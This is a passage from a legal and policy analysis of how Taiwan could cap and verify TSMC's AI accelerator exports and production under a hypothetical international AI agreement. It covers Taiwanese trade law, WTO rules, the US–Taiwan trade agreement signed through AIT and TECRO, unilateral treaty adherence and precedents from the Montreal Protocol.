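The ministry would also need a report for each shipment if the agreement set annual limits. Permits for the United States can last two years, because the country belongs to all four export-control groups. The exporter currently doesn't have to account to the trade office for what it shipped until a month after the last shipment, and exporters that apply electronically don't have to do so at all. If TSMC's customer had a permit to send 500,000 accelerators to Texas by January 2029, the ministry might not have a final count until February 2029, long after the chips were in use.

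Two provisions could support Taipei in refusing a permit simply because an American company had reached its limit. Article 13 gives "international cooperation and agreements" as one of its purposes. Article 16 is more explicit, letting the trade office set export quotas to carry out "pacts or agreements" or for trade negotiations. It is uncertain whether this would include an agreement that Taiwan had not signed, so Taipei would have a stronger legal basis if it had made a separate written commitment.

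The penalties for breaking a quota are small compared with the value of AI chips. The maximum fine is NT$300,000, or about US$10,000, which is probably less than the price of one accelerator. The trade office can also suspend the exporter for three to six months, and it could bring a criminal case if the shipment broke the permit rules for a restricted area. For most destinations, though, parliament would need to enact stronger penalties.

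Taipei could also use Article 6 to suspend exports to a particular country when "international cooperation" requires it. This power would suit serious violations, such as a government expelling the agreement's inspectors. The ministry would have to submit the suspension to parliament for ratification within a month of publishing it, which would give the opposition a say.

### Chips that stay in Taiwan

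The Foreign Trade Act covers imports and exports, so it largely does not apply to an accelerator that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan for a data centre there. This gap matters in practice because in 2025 Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced an AI supercomputer in Taiwan with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators.

Some imported goods are an exception. When a foreign government requires it, a Taiwanese importer gets a certificate that states the intended use and user, and the importer must ask permission to change either. If Nvidia's servers returned to Taiwan after assembly in Mexico, the ministry could use these certificates to track them. Servers assembled in Taiwan from Taiwanese chips would need no import certificate.

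The Act also gives the ministry no clear power to limit production. Refusing export permits would reduce output, because TSMC would not make chips it could not deliver. But customers could store finished accelerators in Taiwan, or use them there and sell the computing power abroad over the internet. A production cap would need a new law that covered wafers and packaging as well as exports.

Taiwan's trade secrets law would not fill this gap, because it does not limit how many chips a company can make with its own technology. The law makes it a more serious crime to steal knowledge of listed "core key technologies" or pass it to a foreign power. In November 2026 the government proposed listing the substrates for advanced AI chips, the base layers on which they sit (聯合新聞網).

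Present law gives Taipei more power to inspect than to regulate production. Article 24 lets the trade office inspect any exporter and ask for documents about its business, so Taipei could already seek TSMC's order and shipping records. TSMC might dispute whether this power covers wafer counts and yields. Officials must keep such information confidential "except for official use", and this exception probably would not let them pass details of Nvidia's orders to a foreign inspectorate.

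Article 20-1 offers a limited precedent for outside inspectors. It allows companies working for a foreign government to inspect goods in Taiwan before shipment, under the ministry's supervision. Governments have used this kind of inspection to check the quantity and price of their imports. An importing country might hire such a company to count accelerators at TSMC's packaging plants. The company would see only goods bound for that country, so it could not work out TSMC's total chip production.

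### What trade law allows

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 and must follow its rules on export restrictions. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits quotas and licences that limit the quantity of exports. A permit that TSMC received automatically after reporting a shipment would probably be acceptable, but a cap on the number of accelerators sold to foreign buyers would need an exception.

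A dispute over Japanese chips shows how broad the prohibition is. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply, both there and in other countries. The Japanese government monitored costs and export prices and pressed companies that charged too little to raise their prices. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that this system restricted exports even though the price limits were not legally binding. Japan's agreement with the United States was no defence against the European complaint. Taipei therefore could not escape the rule by privately asking TSMC to limit its exports.

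Taiwan's best-known defence would be the security exception in Article XXI, which allows a government to do what it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Taiwan could make a strong case for refusing chips to China, which threatens it with force. Taiwan would find it harder to explain why its security required limiting sales to Germany or the United States.

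Taipei might instead defend a cap under GATT's general exception for measures necessary to protect human life. It would have to apply the cap without arbitrary discrimination between countries. A scheme that limited foreign buyers but let companies in Taiwan buy unlimited accelerators would be hard to defend under this exception.

The agreement's parties could avoid most of this with a WTO waiver. Members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, which restricts trade in rough diamonds to keep conflict diamonds off the market. A waiver formally needs approval from three-quarters of the members, but they normally decide by consensus, so China could hold it up. China would have less reason to do so if it had joined the AI agreement.

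Even without a waiver, a WTO complaint would be slow and might not change anything. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. Article XI is about exports, so a production cap that treated Taiwanese and foreign buyers alike would probably fall outside it. Such a cap would be the safest measure under trade law, but it is also the one that would require new legislation from Taipei.

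### Who could change the rules

Taiwan could easily reverse an ordinary listing. The ministry could take accelerators off the controlled list with another notice, restore the American exemption by amending its regulations, or approve every application. Other governments could object, but they could not challenge the decision as a breach of an AI agreement, because Taiwan would not be a party to it.

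A limit written into the Foreign Trade Act would be more stable, because changing it would take a vote in parliament, but it would also be harder to pass, because the opposition controls parliament. Taiwan next elects its president and parliament in January 2028. A KMT government might see less value in following American controls, or it might want to keep a system that gave Taipei a say over accelerators everywhere. A foreign government that wanted the limits to survive a change of power in Taipei would need a promise from Taiwan as well as a law.

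## Taiwan's commitments to the United States through representative offices

Taiwan has promised the United States, in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), that it will bring its chip export rules closer to American ones. The two sides signed the agreement on 12 February 2026, but it had not entered into force by the end of November. The two governments have had no diplomatic relations since 1979, so their representative offices signed for them. An AI agreement could also give Taiwan duties through representative offices.

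### How the two offices make an agreement

The parties to the ART are formally two offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). AIT is a private non-profit corporation that the US government largely funds and directs. TECRO does the work of a Taiwanese embassy in Washington. Taiwan's representative there, Alexander Yui, signed the agreement with Ingrid Larson, managing director of AIT's Washington office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026).

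Neither office can change a tariff or an export rule. Article 1.1 therefore gives each a "designated representative" to carry out its obligations: the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) for AIT, and the Taiwanese cabinet's Office of Trade Negotiations for TECRO. Both can rely on other authorities, so Taiwan's economics ministry would handle the obligations on exports. To avoid calling Taiwan a country, the agreement refers to "the territory represented by TECRO" and defines it by Taiwan's name at the World Trade Organization, the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu.

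The Taiwan Relations Act is the basis for this arrangement in US law. Congress passed it in 1979, after President Carter moved recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The act directs US agencies to deal with Taiwan through AIT and to accept assurances from a Taiwanese body with the authority to give them, a role TECRO fills. An agreement signed by AIT needs the same congressional approval as one signed by the US agency AIT is acting for.

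Agreements made through representative offices get around the lack of recognition, but they cannot replace legislation. Taiwanese companies have long wanted relief from double taxation in the United States, which requires a change to the US tax code. In January 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would provide this relief and let the president negotiate a full tax agreement with Taiwan. 聯合新聞網 reported that in November 2026 Taiwan's finance minister still hoped the Senate would pass it by 20 December, before the new Congress took over.

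Section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act keeps in force all treaties, "including multilateral conventions", that were in force between the United States and Taiwan's government on 31 December 1978, until one side lawfully ends them. Taiwan's old treaties therefore remained in force under American law after other governments had stopped treating Taipei as a party. The section does not cover a new AI agreement, because it applies only to treaties already in force on that date.

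American courts have also considered whether China's treaties cover Taiwan. In *Mingtai Fire & Marine Insurance v. United Parcel Service* (1999), an insurer sought compensation for a package lost on its way from Taiwan to California, arguing that an air transport treaty applied because China had joined it. A federal appeals court followed the US government's position and held that China's membership did not bind Taiwan. An American court would probably reach the same conclusion if China ratified an AI agreement.

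The most complete example of the AIT–TECRO form is a trade agreement that the offices signed in June 2023. It covers subjects such as customs procedures and good regulatory practice but does not cut tariffs. Taiwan's parliament approved it in July. Congress approved it by statute in August, but required the president to certify that Taiwan had taken the steps needed to comply before the agreement could take effect. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Article 5.4 of the ART reaffirms its provisions on exchanging confidential customs information and on compliance visits. Taipei has therefore already accepted some outside checking under an AIT–TECRO agreement, though only for customs matters.

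### What Article 5.2 requires

The ART's export-control duties are in Article 5.2. The main ones apply to Taiwan alone:

| Paragraph | Taiwan's duty | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align with US export controls "in force" and ensure that no one undermines them | How close the match must be |
| 2 | Issue further rules against diverting advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and computing items to "covered nations" | The content of the rules |
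| 3 | Align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for chips | Whether to copy that rule or support it |
| 4 | Set up effective administrative and criminal enforcement | The size of the penalties |
| 5 | "Initiate" legal reforms to allow wider catch-all controls and to cover technology sent electronically | Whether parliament passes them |
| 6 | Consult Washington "with a view to restricting" dealings with companies and people on US sanctions lists and the Entity List | Whether to restrict any particular one |

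The first paragraph also forbids "backfilling", which is when a Taiwanese company supplies what an American company is not allowed to supply. "Covered nations" is a term from a US law on defence purchases and means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ART refers to that law instead of naming the four countries, Congress could arguably extend Taiwan's obligations to another country by amending the law.

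Article 5.2 contains no deadlines, although other parts of the ART give Taiwan six months to accept cars built to American safety standards and three years to ban recruitment fees for factory workers. Taipei could therefore delay action on chip exports without clearly breaking the agreement, especially under paragraph 5, which only requires it to start the reforms.

### What "alignment" could mean

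*The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) examines what "alignment" requires, starting with a letter of 6 August from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Moolenaar pressed BIS to make clear that its January 2025 rule for foundries still applied. Taipei can hardly align with an American rule while a senior American legislator is asking for confirmation that it is in force.

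On a broad reading of paragraph 3, Taiwan would have to write its own version of the foreign direct product rule and claim authority over chips made abroad with Taiwanese technology, for example at TSMC's plants in Japan. On a narrower reading, Taiwan would only have to require a permit for any export from the island that needed an American licence. A company that broke the American rule would then also break Taiwanese law, and a prosecutor in Taipei could prosecute it.

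The narrower reading fits the text better, because the drafters were explicit when they wanted Taiwan to adopt American decisions directly. Article 3.9 requires Taiwan to recognise American findings that a company uses forced labour and presumptively ban imports from it. On the Entity List, Article 5.2 only requires Taiwan to cooperate and consult. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, also seems to expect a partial match. He told Bloomberg in October that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", according to The Straits Times.

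The ART's wording suggests that Taiwan must follow American controls as they change. Paragraph 1 calls those controls "in force", but it calls the multilateral export-control groups "existing", which the ART defines as in effect on the date the agreement enters into force.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS's rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates (except for pre-approved organisations) and for the five countries in South-East Asia and Latin America. None of them is a covered nation, so paragraph 2 would apply only to chips passing through them to China or another covered nation. Under paragraph 3, Taiwan might need a permit rule for each country, which could mean a lot of work for the ministry.

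Taiwan's obligations are less clear when Washington relaxes a control, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. The ban on undermining American controls sets a minimum, so a stricter Taiwanese rule would not violate it. But if the ministry refused to let the chips leave the island, an American company with permission to sell them to China might complain that Taiwan was out of alignment.

### How firmly the ART ties Taiwan

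Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, argues more broadly in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, an article for The Diplomat reposted on QOSHE, that the ART turns TSMC's private compliance with American rules into a joint responsibility of both governments. Paragraph 4 supports his argument, because it would oblige Taiwan to enforce controls itself, including through criminal cases.

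Lin also says that no other American trade agreement has comparable export-control provisions. This is overstated for the general duty to align, since the October 2025 American agreement with Malaysia has similar wording. His claim is more persuasive for the specific duties on chips.

Some of the ART's other security provisions are looser than Lin suggests. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of another country's goods for security reasons and notifies Taiwan, Taiwan must restrict the same goods. But Taiwan has to act only against imports from a territory "as agreed to by the Parties", and only in accordance with its own law. Taipei therefore appears to have a say each time, whereas Lin treats Washington's decision as the trigger.

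Two clauses let the United States end the ART and bring back its reciprocal tariff if Taiwan makes certain agreements with a covered nation, such as China. Article 5.4(6) applies to a new bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement. Lin infers from the word "bilateral" that Taiwan could still join multilateral agreements that include China, which is a fair reading of Article 5.4(6). But Article 4.3 applies to any "digital trade agreement" with a covered nation and does not say "bilateral". If China were a party to an AI agreement that also regulated cloud computing or data flows, Taiwan would want written confirmation that Article 4.3 did not apply.

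The final articles of the ART weigh against Lin's description of the result as an enduring structure, largely insulated from ordinary politics. Either side can leave on six months' notice without the other's consent, and needs to offer talks beforehand only "when practicable". If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, Article 7.4 lets it review the terms and "take action in accordance with its law", again after consultations if practicable, and no panel or court decides who is right.

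If the ministry never put AI chips on its controlled list, the United States could declare a breach and raise tariffs on Taiwanese goods. Taiwan formally has the same right if the United States breaches, but its economy is much smaller and it depends on the United States for weapons. The ART also offers a reward for Taiwan's cooperation, which the United States "may" take into account when it applies its own export controls.

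### Tariff changes and the delay in Taipei

In return for Taiwan's promises, the ART and an investment memorandum of January 2026 cut the American reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20%, on top of existing duties, to 15%, according to Yee. The memorandum is more important for TSMC because it promises Taiwan favourable treatment under the separate Section 232 tariffs on chips. Chips and other technology goods make up over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

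By early March the US Supreme Court had struck down the reciprocal tariffs, removing the legal basis of the 15% rate, and President Trump had replaced them with a general 10% tariff under a different law. ABC Color's *El Parlamento taiwanés examina el pacto comercial con EEUU* (2026) reported that opposition legislators in Taipei questioned whether the ART was still valid. The ART's tariff schedule limits only the duty under Executive Order 14257, which had created the reciprocal tariffs, so the main American promise had little effect once that duty was gone.

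In June USTR named Taiwan among 60 economies that had failed to ban goods made with forced labour and proposed an extra 10% tariff on them (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan lands on initial U.S. list of forced labor tariffs*, 2026). Two days later Taiwan announced a review mechanism for such imports, but the tariff was still due to take effect on 24 July. Taiwan had promised to ban these imports in Article 3.9 of the ART. The ART would not have prevented the tariff even if it had been in force, because Article 7.4 lets both sides impose new tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect their security.

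On 25 November USTR proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan after a separate investigation into excess industrial capacity. The rate would include existing duties and the forced-labour tariff, and Taiwan does not expect a final decision until early 2027 (ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU*, 2026). USTR intends to cap new tariffs at the levels in its trade deals, even those still under negotiation, so the ART is influencing American policy before it has legal force. Taiwanese officials say that nobody needs to sign the agreements again (三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼*). But the schedule still refers to the old executive order, so it would not stop Washington from choosing a higher rate under another law.

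Taiwan's government has used the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Premier Cho Jung-tai told parliament on 6 October that he would submit the ART and the memorandum together once Washington had settled the new tariffs, as 聯合新聞網's *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART* reports. In late November his deputy, Cheng Li-chiun, said that both documents would go to parliament after the terms were final, according to 三立新聞網's *美301報告出爐台灣獲15%稅率 鄭麗君*. The ART takes effect the day after both sides have given notice that they have completed their internal procedures, so 2027 looks like the earliest possible date.

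Parliament can approve, reject or amend the ART. If it rejects or amends the text, the agreement goes back to the responsible agency, which may have to renegotiate. *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho, 2026) reported in February that the two opposition parties would probably approve the agreement and attach non-binding resolutions. The Kuomintang objected to a clause in which Taiwan "resolves" to spend more than 3% of GDP on defence, calling it American interference in Taiwan's budget.

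Kung already cites the ART as a reason for his planned controls on AI chips, although Taiwan is not yet bound by it. Taiwan's government evidently cares more about American tariffs and goodwill than about the exact date its obligations begin. This concern helps the United States now but would be a poor basis for an AI agreement, because Taiwan might do less if the tariffs rose anyway.

### Pax Silica

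In January 2026, Taiwan also associated itself with the Pax Silica declaration, which several governments had already signed, through a joint statement with the United States. Taiwan reportedly did not sign the declaration itself. Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips.

The declaration is a political statement, so neither the signatories nor Taiwan took on legal duties. The arrangement is still a useful model because it avoided the question of whether Taiwan could sign alongside states. The other governments did not have to change their text or their policy on recognition. An AI agreement could use the same pairing, but with binding documents.

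### An AI agreement with a matching AIT–TECRO agreement

The United States would join the AI agreement and promise the other parties that it would secure Taiwan's participation. The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) would then sign a separate agreement setting out Taiwan's duties. Taiwan would have to limit accelerator production, require export permits for every destination, report TSMC's orders and admit inspectors. TECRO could name the economics ministry, which already issues export permits, as its designated representative.

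Article 3.6 of the ART requires Taiwan to adopt the laws needed to comply with the "substantive terms" of 13 intellectual-property treaties. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that does not admit Taiwan, administers most of them. A matching agreement could likewise require Taiwan to follow the substantive terms of the AI agreement's chapters on chips, so it would not need to copy out the whole AI agreement.

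The word "substantive" also limits what this method can do. Taiwan can protect a foreign patent as a treaty requires, but this does not make it a member of the treaty's filing system or give it a vote on changes. Under an AI agreement, Taiwan would have to obey production limits set by a body on which it had no seat. It might accept this if the matching agreement required the United States to consult it before each vote and bound it to a new limit only after it agreed. The other parties would dislike the last condition because it would give Taipei a veto over new limits on the factories that matter most.

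Once the ART is in force, Washington could try a shortcut by putting the AI agreement's limits into BIS's rules and asking Taiwan to align with them under Article 5.2. This would help with shipments to Malaysia or Germany. It would not cover accelerators that stayed in Taiwan, or direct shipments to American buyers, because BIS's rules do not treat those shipments as exports. Taipei could also object that it agreed to Article 5.2 to keep chips from hostile countries, not to ration them among friendly ones.

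Article 5.2 could even hinder an AI agreement. Paragraph 9 forbids Taiwan from making any arrangement for "science and technology cooperation", explicitly including AI, with the authorities of "countries of concern". The ART does not define countries of concern, but China is surely one. If Chinese officials sat on the AI agreement's technical body, giving that body TSMC's production data might violate paragraph 9. The offices could amend the ART to add an exception. An amendment normally takes effect 60 days after the second side gives notice of its approval.

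Taiwan's economics ministry would have a much stronger claim to its export-quota power under a signed AIT–TECRO agreement than under an AI agreement that Taiwan had not signed. Taiwan would still need a new law to cap production, and the United States would need one to limit American buyers. The 2023 agreement took 18 months with far less at stake. The AI agreement would therefore need a provision for the period when the United States has ratified it but Taiwan's parliament has not yet voted.

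### What the other parties could enforce

Only the United States would have a direct claim against Taiwan:

| | Under the AI agreement | Under the AIT–TECRO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Owes the other parties whatever it promised about Taiwan | Can demand that Taiwan comply, and penalise it under US law |
| Taiwan | Has no duties and no vote | Owes its duties to the United States |
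| Japan, China and other parties | Can hold the United States to its promise | Have no claim unless the text gives them one |

Suppose the AI agreement allowed TSMC to make a million accelerators a year in Taiwan and inspectors counted 1,050,000. Japan could not bring a complaint against Taipei, but it could complain to Washington, and the result would depend on what the United States had promised. If the United States had promised only to "seek" Taiwan's compliance, it could answer that it had held consultations and sent a letter of protest. If it had promised to "ensure" that production stayed within the limit, the extra 50,000 accelerators would put the United States itself in breach. Japan could then use any remedy in the AI agreement, such as suspending its own limits.

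The other parties would want the stronger promise, but American negotiators would hesitate to answer for a factory that Taiwan's government regulates. The negotiators might make that promise for matters that BIS can control, such as deliveries to other countries, and offer only their best efforts on the rest. But the rest would include chips shipped directly from Taiwan to American data centres, and other governments would trust Washington least about those chips.

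The matching agreement would also need to be harder to end than the ART. If it used the ART's exit clause, Taipei or Washington could end Taiwan's duties in six months while the AI agreement continued for everyone else. The United States could promise the other parties not to end the matching agreement without their consent, but Taiwan could still leave. A longer notice period would give inspectors time to check TSMC's stocks and the other parties time to adjust their own limits.

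The AIT–TECRO text could let other parties receive TSMC's figures directly or ask for an inspection. Friendly governments could go further and make their own agreements. Japan, for example, deals with Taiwan through the Japan–Taiwan Exchange Association, so an agreement between this body and its Taiwanese counterpart would give Tokyo its own claim. China and Taiwan have a similar pair of bodies, which signed a trade agreement in 2010, but Beijing cut off their regular contact in 2016. While that lasts, China could formally complain about TSMC only to the United States.

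## Unilateral adherence to treaties Taiwan cannot join

Under a matching agreement between the two representative offices, Taiwan would owe its duties only to the United States. But it could also make a promise to all the parties to an AI agreement, by publicly declaring that it would follow the rules on chips and passing a law that made TSMC follow them. This is called unilateral adherence, in which a government publicly commits to follow a treaty it has not joined and usually backs that commitment with domestic law. No other government has to sign anything with Taiwan. Taiwan has treated several UN human-rights treaties this way since 2009, and its record gives some idea of how well it keeps such promises when they become inconvenient.

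### The two human-rights covenants

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as fair trials and free speech, and a companion covenant covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as work, health and education. The Republic of China signed both while it held China's UN seat, probably on 5 October 1967. A Taipei Times commentary gives the year as 1976, but it also places the signature 42 years before Taiwan's 2009 law, which implies 1967. Taipei lost the seat before ratifying either covenant.

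Taiwan's parliament passed an act to implement the covenants on 31 March 2009, and the president promulgated it on 22 April, according to Shope's *The Adoption and Function of International Instruments*. Taiwan also tried to deposit ratifications with the UN. The Secretary-General rejected them on 15 June, citing Resolution 2758, according to *The Problems with the Incorporation of International Human Rights Law in Taiwan*.

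The act did not need the UN's acceptance to take effect. Article 2 gives the covenants' protections domestic legal status, so people in Taiwan can rely on them in court. Article 4 requires every government agency to respect them, and Article 8 gave agencies two years to change any conflicting laws. The government missed that deadline for some laws, and in the early years the courts cited the covenants only occasionally.

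Article 6 requires a system of reports "in accordance with the two Covenants". Parties to the covenants send their reports to UN committees, which question officials and publish recommendations. Taiwan could not do this, so it invited ten foreign experts to Taipei to carry out the review. They included Manfred Nowak, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, and the law professors Philip Alston and Jerome Cohen. The experts published their findings on 1 March 2013, and Taiwan held further reviews in 2017 and 2022.

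By 2021 Taiwan had brought five of the UN's nine core human-rights treaties into its law through such acts, according to *Incorporation of International Human Rights Conventions into Domestic Legislation*. It had validly ratified a sixth, on racial discrimination, in 1970, but expected to produce its first report on that treaty under the new system only in 2023, later than for the treaties whose ratifications the UN had refused.

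### What the reviews changed

The experts' 2013 findings covered a national human-rights commission and the UN treaties that Taiwan had not yet adopted. Parliament passed acts on children's rights and disability rights in 2014, and the commission opened in 2020. Both causes already had supporters in Taiwan, so the experts were not solely responsible for these changes, but their reviews gave supporters an official document to cite and a date on which ministers would have to answer for any delay.

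Taiwan has moved more slowly on the UN's torture convention. The cabinet approved a bill to implement it in December 2020, but parliament had still not passed the bill in May 2022, according to *Implementation of the Convention against Torture in Taiwan* (Doubek, 2022). Doubek argues that what Taiwan adopts depends entirely on what people there are willing to adopt, and warns that the government could pick the rights it likes and interpret them in its own way.

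Taiwan has openly gone against the experts' advice on the death penalty. The civil and political covenant allows executions only for "the most serious crimes" and lets every condemned prisoner seek a pardon. In March 2013 the experts urged Taiwan to stop executions at once, as a step towards abolition, but it executed six people the following month. In September 2024 Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the death penalty for the gravest murders, with stricter safeguards, and the government carried out another execution in January 2025.

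The covenant does not itself ban the death penalty, so Taiwan did not automatically breach it by ignoring this advice. But the case does show that outside review has little force when a government and most of its voters disagree with the reviewers. Limits on TSMC could easily become that kind of issue, because a panel that told Taiwan to cut accelerator production would be asking it to give up far more money than any human-rights recommendation has cost it.

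### Whether a promise binds without a treaty

The covenants bind Taiwanese officials because Taiwan's parliament made them domestic law. But to hold Taiwan to a promise on chips, a foreign government would need an obligation in international law. The main authority on promises made outside treaties is the *Nuclear Tests* judgment of 1974.

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and two of his ministers said publicly that these tests would end. The Court held that the statements bound France, so it had nothing left to decide. *Taiwan's Participation in Global Climate Regime* (Cheng, 2017) quotes the central passage of the judgment, under which an undertaking is binding "if given publicly, and with an intent to be bound". No other state has to accept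 the undertaking or offer anything in return.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, developed this idea into ten Guiding Principles. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat them as a good summary of the law. The act of 2009 meets only some of their conditions:

| Condition | The 2009 act | An AI declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Published, but addressed to Taiwan's own agencies | Published and addressed to other governments |
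| Intent to be bound | Not stated, though the attempted ratification suggests it | Stated in so many words |
| Competent authority: normally a head of state, head of government or foreign minister | Passed by parliament and promulgated by the president | Made by the president, with parliament's approval |
| Clear and specific terms | As clear as the covenants | Chip thresholds, quantities and dates |
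| No arbitrary revocation | Silent, so parliament can repeal it like any other law | Notice period and grounds for withdrawal |

Under the Principles, whether a declaration can be revoked depends on what it says about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. If Japan had limited its purchases of accelerators because Taiwan had promised to limit production, Taiwan would find it harder to withdraw suddenly.

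Taiwan has made vaguer promises before. In 1992 it declared itself willing to "voluntarily comply" with the UN's climate convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Cheng thinks such declarations may already bind Taiwan, and reports that some Taiwanese scholars fear it could take on a treaty's duties without a vote or any of the treaty's rights. But a promise to comply "voluntarily" is weak evidence of an intent to be bound, because it can also mean Taiwan remains free to stop.

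A more basic difficulty is that the judgment and the Principles refer only to states. Taiwan can argue that they should apply to it anyway, partly because the Principles base the obligation to keep such promises on good faith, and other governments can rely on a promise about TSMC just as much whether or not they recognise the government that made it. Many lawyers also hold that recognition merely acknowledges a state that already exists. On that view, Taiwan could qualify as a state for this purpose even though most governments do not call it one.

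A later case also suggests that a declaration by Taiwan could be binding. In 1975 the president of Mali said in an interview that his country would accept a commission's findings on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the statement did not bind Mali, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement instead. Taiwan cannot make an ordinary agreement with most governments on a subject like this, so a court would have less reason to dismiss its declaration as political.

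In its 2008 declaration of independence, Kosovo similarly said that it would be "legally bound" by specified commitments and that all states were entitled to rely on them. Many governments still do not recognise Kosovo, but the drafters evidently believed that a disputed state could bind itself this way.

However, the Commission expressly limited its Principles to formal declarations by states. A government that regards Taiwan as part of China could say that the president in Taipei has no more authority to bind anyone internationally than a provincial governor. Under the Principles, governments' reactions also help determine what a declaration means. If China protested and other governments said nothing, Taiwan's promise would look less like a legal obligation.

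A clear declaration by Taiwan that it will follow a treaty would probably bind it in its dealings with governments that chose to rely on the declaration, though no court is likely to confirm this. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, so a government suing Taiwan there would first have to argue that Taiwan was a state. If Taiwan broke its commitment, the treaty's parties would be more likely to restrict trade than to sue.

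### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with Taiwan

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Article 4 bans its parties from trading these chemicals with "any State not party". Article 4(8) allows trade with an outsider if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully and has submitted data to prove it.

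British government files from 1992 and 1993 show why the parties did not use this exception for Taiwan, even though it might seem to fit perfectly. Britain had a commercial interest because British companies owned production facilities in Taiwan, and the British colony of Hong Kong traded CFCs with the island. Officials were also unsure whether China's membership covered Taiwan. *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol*, a letter from Hong Kong, challenges a suggestion from London that it would.

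At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British diplomats tried to arrange either a formal decision on Taiwan or an informal understanding about Article 4. Taiwan then drew attention to the issue with a public statement. The statement ended any prospect of China's agreement for the foreseeable future, according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

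The parties could legally decide the matter by a two-thirds majority, without China's agreement. In *Montreal Protocol*, a Foreign Office minute, Hogwood (1993) doubts that they would ever do so. The parties feared that China would leave, and British environment officials called its participation "the jewel in the crown".

Britain settled on a reading that the US State Department already favoured, which was that if Taiwan was not a state, it could not be a "State not party", so the trade ban did not apply to it. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) explains that the alternative was to treat Taiwan as a non-party and stop the trade. Barrett (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, gives a government lawyer's view that the favoured reading was legitimate but "rather literal", and did not fully fit the treaty's environmental aims. She also saw a danger that, under the alternative,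 the parties could never lift the ban if they could never agree on Taiwan.

Britain then had to persuade its European partners, because the European Community's regulation restricted trade with "non-Parties", a term that could include Taiwan. Barrett noted that by June 1993 the European Commission's new draft used "any State not party" in four of the five relevant articles. In 2006 the Commission issued a separate decision on trade in these substances with Taiwan, using the island's World Trade Organization name (*Commission Decision of 6 March 2006*). Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department tells licence applicants that trade with Taiwan "is acceptable under the Montreal Protocol".

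The British reading kept the trade going, but Hogwood conceded that Britain would lose its leverage over Taiwan, since it could tell Taipei that it expected compliance but would find this difficult to enforce. The Department of Trade and Industry added that the reading created no rights or obligations between Taiwan and the parties. Its official Ian Fletcher argued that the parties could still restrict trade on their own initiative if Taiwan's policy on CFCs fell short, and defend the restrictions under the health exception in world trade law.

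Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's main controls even though it cannot join. It has produced no ozone-depleting substances since 2004, and it told the World Trade Organization in 2020 that it bans certain imports under a regulation named after the protocol (WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020)). Its officials have also travelled to meetings of the parties, including the 2018 meeting in Quito, but they cannot vote.

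Cheng traces this caution partly to an earlier dispute over rhinoceros horn. In September 1993 a committee of the treaty on trade in endangered species found that controls by China and "the competent authorities in Taipei" were inadequate, and asked the parties to consider measures up to a ban on wildlife trade. In 1994 the United States imposed trade sanctions on Taiwan under US law, and Taiwan's parliament tightened the island's wildlife law that October. Taiwan had no vote in the treaty and no right under it to contest the finding. Cheng describes a lasting fear in Taiwan that other environmental treaties will also lead to sanctions.

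### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention is harsher

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with outsiders, but it has no equivalent of Article 4(8). It divides dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Parties may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other parties. Since April 2000 the same has generally applied to Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas also used in inks and dyes. Parties may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to an outsider if the outsider's government certifies that they are for peaceful use.

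| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with a state that has not joined | Banned for controlled substances | Banned for Schedules 1 and 2, with limited exceptions; allowed with a certificate for Schedule 3 |
| Can an outsider restore trade by complying? | Yes, if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies | No, it has to join |
| Effect on Taiwan | Britain and the United States read the ban as not applying | Depends on whether a government treats Taiwan as an outside state, as part of China or as neither |

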